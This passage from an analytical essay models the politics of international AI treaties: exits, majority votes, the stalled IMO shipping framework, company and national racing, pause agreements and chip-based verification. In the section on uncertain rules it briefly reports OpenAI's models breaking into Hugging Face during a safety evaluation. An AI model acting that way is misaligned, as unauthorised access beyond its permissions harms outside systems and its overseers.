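A wants to join if the union covers only warnings. But once the union exists, B, C and D have a majority for adding the labelling rule, and A would then be better off outside. If A foresees this, it never joins, and the others lose its contribution. Alesina and colleagues therefore recommend that a union commit in its founding treaty to a limited set of policies, starting with those that have the strongest spillovers. They show that the union is then at least as large as it would be without the commitment, and that a majority of its members prefer it.

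An AI treaty could follow this advice by listing its duties and requiring unanimity to add more. However, the duties listed in 2027 might be the wrong ones by 2030. Negotiators could reduce this risk by fixing the subjects the treaty covers and leaving the technical details open.

### Who leaves

A country that joins willingly may change its mind after an election. Kobielarz (2022), in *A Theory of International Unions with Exits*, adds this possibility to the model and finds that countries leave too readily because each ignores what the others lose.

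Suppose the union covers only warnings, with a rule at 5.2, and a new government in A wants 1 instead of 2. A loses 2.6 by staying. If it leaves and the rule doesn't change, the other four lose 1.6 each, or 6.2 in total. Any payment between 2.6 and 6.2 would keep A in and leave all five better off. Kobielarz compares this to the eurozone crisis, when Greece received financial help worth more than 40% of its 2010 GDP and kept the euro. But payments also reward threats to leave, and in practice it is hard to tell a real threat from a bluff.

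The members could instead relax the common rule to 4.1, which is just enough for A to stay. A, B and C would support this, but E would gain only 3.1 from membership, compared with 4.4 if A left and the rule stayed at 5.2. Such concessions can therefore win a majority while leaving the members that prefer the strictest rules worse off.

Another remedy is for members to agree, when the union forms, on a penalty for leaving. In the model, the penalty is pure waste if a country leaves anyway. But all members may still want it at the outset, because each values the others' commitment more than its own freedom to leave. For AI, a penalty could also deter countries from joining, a problem the model leaves out because it starts with an existing union.

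The members must also decide what to offer a country that has left. They would usually gain from continuing to cooperate with it in some form, but if other members can claim the same terms, the offer may lead them to leave too. For example, a country that left an AI treaty might ask to keep receiving incident warnings without following the testing rules. The remaining members could reasonably refuse, even if sharing warnings with that one country would make them safer.

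### The shipping vote

A recent shipping vote shows what can happen to a common rule with majority support. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates international shipping, approved its net-zero framework in April 2025. The framework would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and make ships that exceed the limits pay. Most of the money would go to a fund that would be used partly to help developing countries.

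Governments met in London from October 14 to 17 to adopt it. Adoption required two-thirds of the treaty parties voting, but a motion to postpone the decision needed only a simple majority. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. If four countries had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied.

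A week earlier, three members of the US cabinet had threatened countries that supported the framework. The possible measures included port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions, according to S&P Global. CIMAC, an association of engine makers and users, reports that lobbying at the meeting was unprecedented and that some member states changed their positions. We can't tell how many votes the threats changed, because some governments also had their own objections to the framework.

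The threat needed to defeat a rule can be much smaller than the payments needed to secure everyone's consent to it. In the example with β at 0.5, securing everyone's consent to a rule of 6 takes payments of at least 6. To defeat the same rule in a majority vote, an opponent only has to threaten C with a loss of more than 2, since C is the supporter with the least to gain. If C believes the threat and gives in, the opponent doesn't have to carry it out.

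The delay didn't lead to agreement. In spring 2026, the IMO scheduled further negotiations and, tentatively, an adoption vote for December 4, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026). In September, observers estimated that at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports. But the IMO used December 4 to extend its regular meeting, so the vote did not take place. Some delegations had also begun to argue that the existing treaty doesn't allow mandatory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

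Instead, governments approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. The text replaces the two levels of emission targets with a single level that would later split in two, and it doesn't set the targets themselves. It also lets companies that miss their target invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The measures would start in 2029 at the earliest instead of 2027, and even this version may not get a majority.

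Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a global rule (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*). Like the technology companies that ask for a single AI rule, they were worried about a patchwork of national and regional rules. The savings from one rule were not enough to overcome the opposition of the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers.

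A worldwide vote on frontier AI would probably be even easier to disrupt. The IMO has a long-established treaty and voting procedure, while AI negotiators would first have to create both. If the United States opposed the rule, it could threaten to impose sanctions and to withhold chips and access to its companies' models.

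## Checking where the models fail for frontier AI

The United States could disrupt a worldwide vote on AI because it hosts several of the leading developers. The five-jurisdiction example, however, assumes that every jurisdiction's strictness matters equally to the others. This and several other assumptions made the example easy to solve, but each can be wrong for frontier AI, and the errors don't all push the answer in the same direction.

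### A few countries host nearly all the developers

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls the United States and China the two dominant actors in AI development. Suppose that only A and E host frontier developers, and that the preferences are again 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Strictness in B, C and D protects nobody abroad, while each unit of strictness in A or E is worth 0.625 to every other jurisdiction.

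| Gain from a uniform rule at 5 | A | B | C | D | E | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | −5.125 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 3 |
| A stays out | −0.625 | −2.625 | −1.125 | −0.625 | −0.5 | 0 |

A majority supports the rule as long as A has to comply. If A can refuse, everyone loses, because the only country with developers that changes its rule is E, which relaxes it from 6 to 5.

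Equal weights therefore overstate how useful majority support is and understate the value of small deals. If A and E each become one unit stricter than they would be alone, they gain 0.125 each, and B, C and D gain 1.25 each without signing anything. An analyst can correct the error by using a separate β for each pair of countries and checking both whether a majority would accept the rule and whether the countries with developers would.

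### Rules that differ in kind

Ranking rules on a single strictness scale also makes votes look more predictable than they are. Suppose three jurisdictions, P, Q and R, vote on packages that combine pre-release testing with protection of model weights. P wants neither, Q wants testing at level 6 and no protection, and R wants testing at level 3 and protection at level 5. Each prefers the package closest to what it wants.

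| Contest (testing, protection) | Winner | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) against (5, 2) | (5, 2) | Q and R |
| (5, 2) against (2, 3) | (2, 3) | P and R |
| (2, 3) against (2, 0) | (2, 0) | P and Q |

Every package loses to one of the others. If two of them compete first and the winner faces the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

One fix is to vote on each duty separately, which gives medians of 3 for testing and 0 for protection. But Q and R would both prefer 4 and 1, so this result lasts only if the procedure forbids package deals.

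### If the benefits have a threshold

In the payoff formula, each extra unit of strictness helps a little, but catastrophic risk might depend on a threshold. Suppose the five countries avert a catastrophe only if their total strictness reaches 25, and averting it is worth 5 to each of them. Without an agreement, the total is 20. A uniform rule at 5 reaches the threshold, so A loses 4.5 at home but gains 5. A also has no reason to cheat, because if it stayed at 2, the total would be only 22 and A would lose the gain of 5. All five countries therefore support the rule. With smooth benefits and a β of 0.25, A would lose 4 overall under the same rule.

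This works only if everyone knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 30, a total of 25 has a 50% chance of being enough. A then gives up 4.5 for an expected gain of 2.5. If A stays at 2 while the others adopt the rule, it gives up nothing and still has an expected gain of 1. Uncertainty about the threshold brings back free riding, much as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment.

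The smooth formula is therefore a reasonable approximation while the threshold is unknown. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the same idea to model two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. In that model, the risk at each step is equivalent to a fixed danger point at an unknown level of technology. For a vote on AI rules, β then depends on the chance that one more unit of strictness prevents a disaster and on the loss that disaster would cause. Better evidence about where the danger begins could abruptly change β and the result of the vote.

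### If nobody knows which rules work

The formula also assumes that a stricter rule reduces risk by a known amount. For frontier AI, it can be uncertain whether a stricter rule lowers or raises risk, because safety testing can itself cause harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety evaluation.

This uncertainty is a reason not to choose one rule too early. Suppose five jurisdictions can choose among five testing methods, each with a 30% chance of working, and regulators can tell after a year whether a method works. If all five must use the same method and can switch once, they have a 51% chance of using a working method in the second year. If each starts with a different method and they then copy one that worked, the chance is 83%.

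But separate jurisdictions may not run useful experiments. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Callander and Harstad model districts that choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. Each would rather learn from the others' experiments than run its own. To discourage this, districts choose policies that are less useful to their neighbours, which makes the policies too different from one another. Callander and Harstad propose letting districts experiment first and harmonise afterwards. This can give each district more reason to experiment and to choose a policy the others could accept, because its own policy might become the common rule.

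Illinois's yearly audits could be such an experiment, which is another reason to prefer a federal floor to a uniform rule without audits.

The argument for waiting is much weaker for rules meant to prevent rare disasters. Regulators can find out within a year whether companies report incidents on time, but they can learn little from a year without a catastrophe about whether a rule prevented one. Trying the wrong rule could also cause irreversible harm.

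### When an incident changes preferences

The models treat preferences as fixed, but the Australian government changed its preferences less than three months after it learned of the Medicare breach. A count of the countries that support a common rule, if made before an incident, can therefore be badly out of date afterwards.

An incident may not increase support for a common rule. If every country wants one more unit of strictness than before, the winning rule rises by one unit and each country's gain from it stays the same. If only the lax countries become more cautious, a uniform rule can even lose its majority. The table assumes that A and B now want 4, like C, while D and E still want 5 and 6.

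| Gain from C's favourite uniform rule | A | B | C | D | E | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident, β = 0.25, rule at 5 | −4 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B want 4, β = 0.25, rule at 5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| A and B want 4, β = 0.5, rule at 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

In the second row, A and B tighten their own rules without an agreement, so C has less to gain from one. In the third row, the incident has also convinced governments that they depend more on one another's care. This doubles β, and all five support the rule. An incident at home is more likely to convince governments of this if a foreign model caused it, as in the Medicare breach, than if a domestic model did.

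Analysts can't predict the next incident, but they can repeat the vote count with the preferences it might produce. Negotiators could also draft a rule in advance, since interest in one may not last long after an incident.

### When countries value a lead

In the models so far, other countries' strictness matters only because it makes the world safer. But a country that values being ahead in AI also gains an advantage when a rival is strict, and loses part of its lead when it is strict itself.

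To add this to the formula, suppose each jurisdiction also gains 1 for every unit by which the others' average strictness exceeds its own, and loses 1 for every unit by which the average falls below its own. This is the same as lowering every *t* by 1 and raising β from 0.25 to 0.5. Without an agreement, the five now choose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Under a uniform rule nobody has an advantage, so C's favourite is still 5.

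| Gain from a uniform rule at 5 | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | −4 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Rivalry | −5 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Rivalry makes the common rule more valuable because it worsens the outcome without one. Only country A loses more than before, since it had the biggest advantage from being lax. But rivalry also makes cheating more attractive. C could gain 2 by secretly going back to the rule it would choose alone, compared with 0.5 without rivalry. A model without rivalry therefore understates both the benefit of an agreement and the difficulty of keeping it.

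### Why companies race

Companies also compete for a lead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule, and why.

The model has three companies. Each uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year lead over two tied rivals raises its chance from a third to 55%. But finishing sooner leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three.

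Gan measures the incentive to race by how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated risk before a company accepts it. For companies under a common rule, the answer is *r*, the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. For a company that decides alone, it is:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies, π is the prize's share of everything they could win, and κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 0.25% under a common rule and about 8.3% for a company that decides alone. In the 8.3% figure, 0.25 percentage points come from what is lost by waiting, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the risk its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

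| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The 75% and the 18 months are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set κ so that the companies would choose to race at this speed, which largely explains why the contest accounts for so much of the hurdle.

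The contest's share of the extra risk is less certain. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each company first has to count all the risk from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39%. The two figures average 65%, but the average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. So the shared risk could be a larger part of the problem than the contest.

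A single company holding back achieves much less than a common rule. If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that it won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. The accord's audits could still lead companies to put more effort into safety. But if every company raised its safety share to 25%, they would also raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work. The comparison shows why a single strictness scale can mislead, since it would have to rank both safety effort and limits on speed.

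### A national rule with a foreign rival

A common rule for companies in one country can fail if another country keeps racing. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models this with a follower country that starts six months behind the leader. If the leader's companies cut capability research to a 0.06% share, the follower overtakes them after about 14 months. If the leader has to stay ahead, the best common share is 2.5%, which leaves the worldwide chance of catastrophe at 57%.

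Some national rules even make the world less safe. If the leader adopts a ceiling on monthly risk, the chance of a catastrophe from its own AI falls from 75% to 65%, but the worldwide chance rises from 80% to 97%. The ceiling mainly slows the leader late in the race, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. In the payoff formula, the leader's stricter rule has a negative spillover. These figures come from the same illustrative scenario, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

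### When rivals can agree to slow down

For two countries considering a pause, Gan derives a condition that combines joining with complying. Let *C* be a country's payoff if both pause, *R* if both race, and *T* if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time. The response window is the time a country has to react to the other's secret advance. If both countries have the same payoffs, a pause can hold if:

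ln[(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)] ÷ response window ≤ (*C* − *R*) ÷ cost of monitoring

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring that either country would pay for. In Gan's example, *C* is 2.5, *R* is 1, *T* is 3.2 and monitoring costs 27 per unit. At the start, the window is 12 months, so the countries need 0.032 units of monitoring and would pay for 0.056. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so after 24 months a cheater could catch up in less than half the time. The countries then need 0.067 units, which is more than they would pay for, and the agreement no longer holds.

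Some changes to the example matter a great deal:

- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Halving the cost would be enough at the start.
- If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement holds until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.
- If only finishing first matters, a secret advance by the follower isn't decisive. It overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first.

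At the start, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a government from cheating. At that level, a government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when rivals slow down without a treaty. In its two-firm model, safety research gradually raises the safe level of capability. Exceeding that level risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Here *a* is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, *b* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' maximum speed. The outcome depends on *h*, a measure of the risk from racing.

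| Risk | What can last |
|---|---|
| *h* below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Racing, but not permanent restraint |
| *h* between the two limits | Either racing or restraint |
| *h* above (1 − *g*)*a* | Restraint, but not racing regardless of the rival |

For example, if *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At 90% of maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as making AI safer. The paper suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

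In the middle case, both firms do better if they slow down together, but neither can achieve this alone. A common rule might then need little enforcement, because it mainly has to assure each side that the other will slow down too. In the low-risk case, a signed rule would not last without penalties.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In the middle case, when rivals see a firm's new model only at its release, restraint lasts only if the delay between development and release is short enough. With a longer delay, the firm could build up a lasting lead before its rivals responded.

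Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* adds doubt about whether the rival would ever stop, in a case where each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other would. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. More transparency can then do harm at first, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see. Once detection is fast enough, stopping at once can again be a stable outcome.

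### Whether governments follow the rule they signed

A common rule can lose its majority support if even one country cheats. In the example without rivalry, C gains 0.5 from a uniform rule at 5 when β is 0.25. If A signs but secretly stays at 2, C loses 0.25, and only D and E still gain. Models that assume full compliance therefore make a common rule look better than it is. An analyst should use the strictness each government would probably apply, which may be well below what it agrees to.

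Verification could narrow that gap, but some rules are much easier to verify than others. *Part III* of a report series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses devices inside AI chips that could prove to other countries how the chips' owners use them. Governments would first have to agree on a design they all trust, then oversee production and keep a registry of chip plants, chips and data centres. One proposed check is to pick one in a thousand finished devices at random and test it thoroughly. If someone slipped a thousand compromised devices into production, this check would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if they slipped in only one, the chance would be 0.1%.

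Breaking a rule on how companies develop AI would take many compromised chips, but smuggling a powerful model out of the system might take only one. A common rule on large training runs is therefore easier to verify in this way than one on the security of model weights. Both rules would also need other checks, and Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations.

Governments could start by sharing information, a smaller step than agreeing on a rule. *The Closing Window* suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would help both judge when they need a rule, though it wouldn't prove that either complies with one.

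### How a weak rule can lower safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show that a weak minimum standard can make a product less safe than it would be with no standard. In their model, one company develops a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some level. A second company adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety.

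Suppose the revenue equals the final safety level, the two companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator requires the second company to deliver at least 0.49, the developer can add nothing, because the second company still makes a small profit by adding all 0.49 itself. The developer saves its costs, the second company loses nearly all its profit, and safety falls to 0.49. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety.

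This can't happen if the standard is at or above the level the companies would reach without it. Setting a standard for each company can also make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the second company 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without the standards, each would have liked to promise more effort, but neither could trust the other to keep its promise.

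Not every model predicts that weak standards backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that minimum standards for either the developer or the companies that use its AI model increase investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to competition between those companies, which Laufer and his co-authors don't model directly. But Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic output or bad advice and excludes catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether weak standards would backfire for frontier AI.

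A weak common floor among countries doesn't backfire in this way if it applies to each government's own effort. Requiring A to reach 3 doesn't let E pass its work on to A. Even in Crémer and Palfrey's model, where strict jurisdictions respond to a higher floor by reducing their own effort, raising the floor never reduces total effort.

The danger returns if the floor applies to the finished product and binds only the countries where companies sell it. The developer's home government could then relax its own rule and leave the remaining safety work to the importing countries. To prevent this, the floor should also bind the countries where companies develop the models. Setting it no lower than current practice would help too, but a floor that strict might get fewer votes.

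### What simple models can still rule out

With so many possible errors, nobody should use the five-jurisdiction example to forecast a vote. It is better at exposing arguments that don't work.

A country does at least as well under a floor as under a uniform rule set at the same level, as long as stricter rules elsewhere don't harm it. Under that condition, the argument that a uniform rule protects the country better is wrong, even if two countries host all the developers, catastrophe happens only past a threshold, or governments value a lead over other countries.

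In Gan's model, an agreement between rivals can hold for a year and a half even though each would gain from cheating if nobody were watching. The gain from cheating is therefore not enough to show that such an agreement can't work. An opponent also needs to show that detection would be too slow or too expensive, which inspectors and engineers can investigate.
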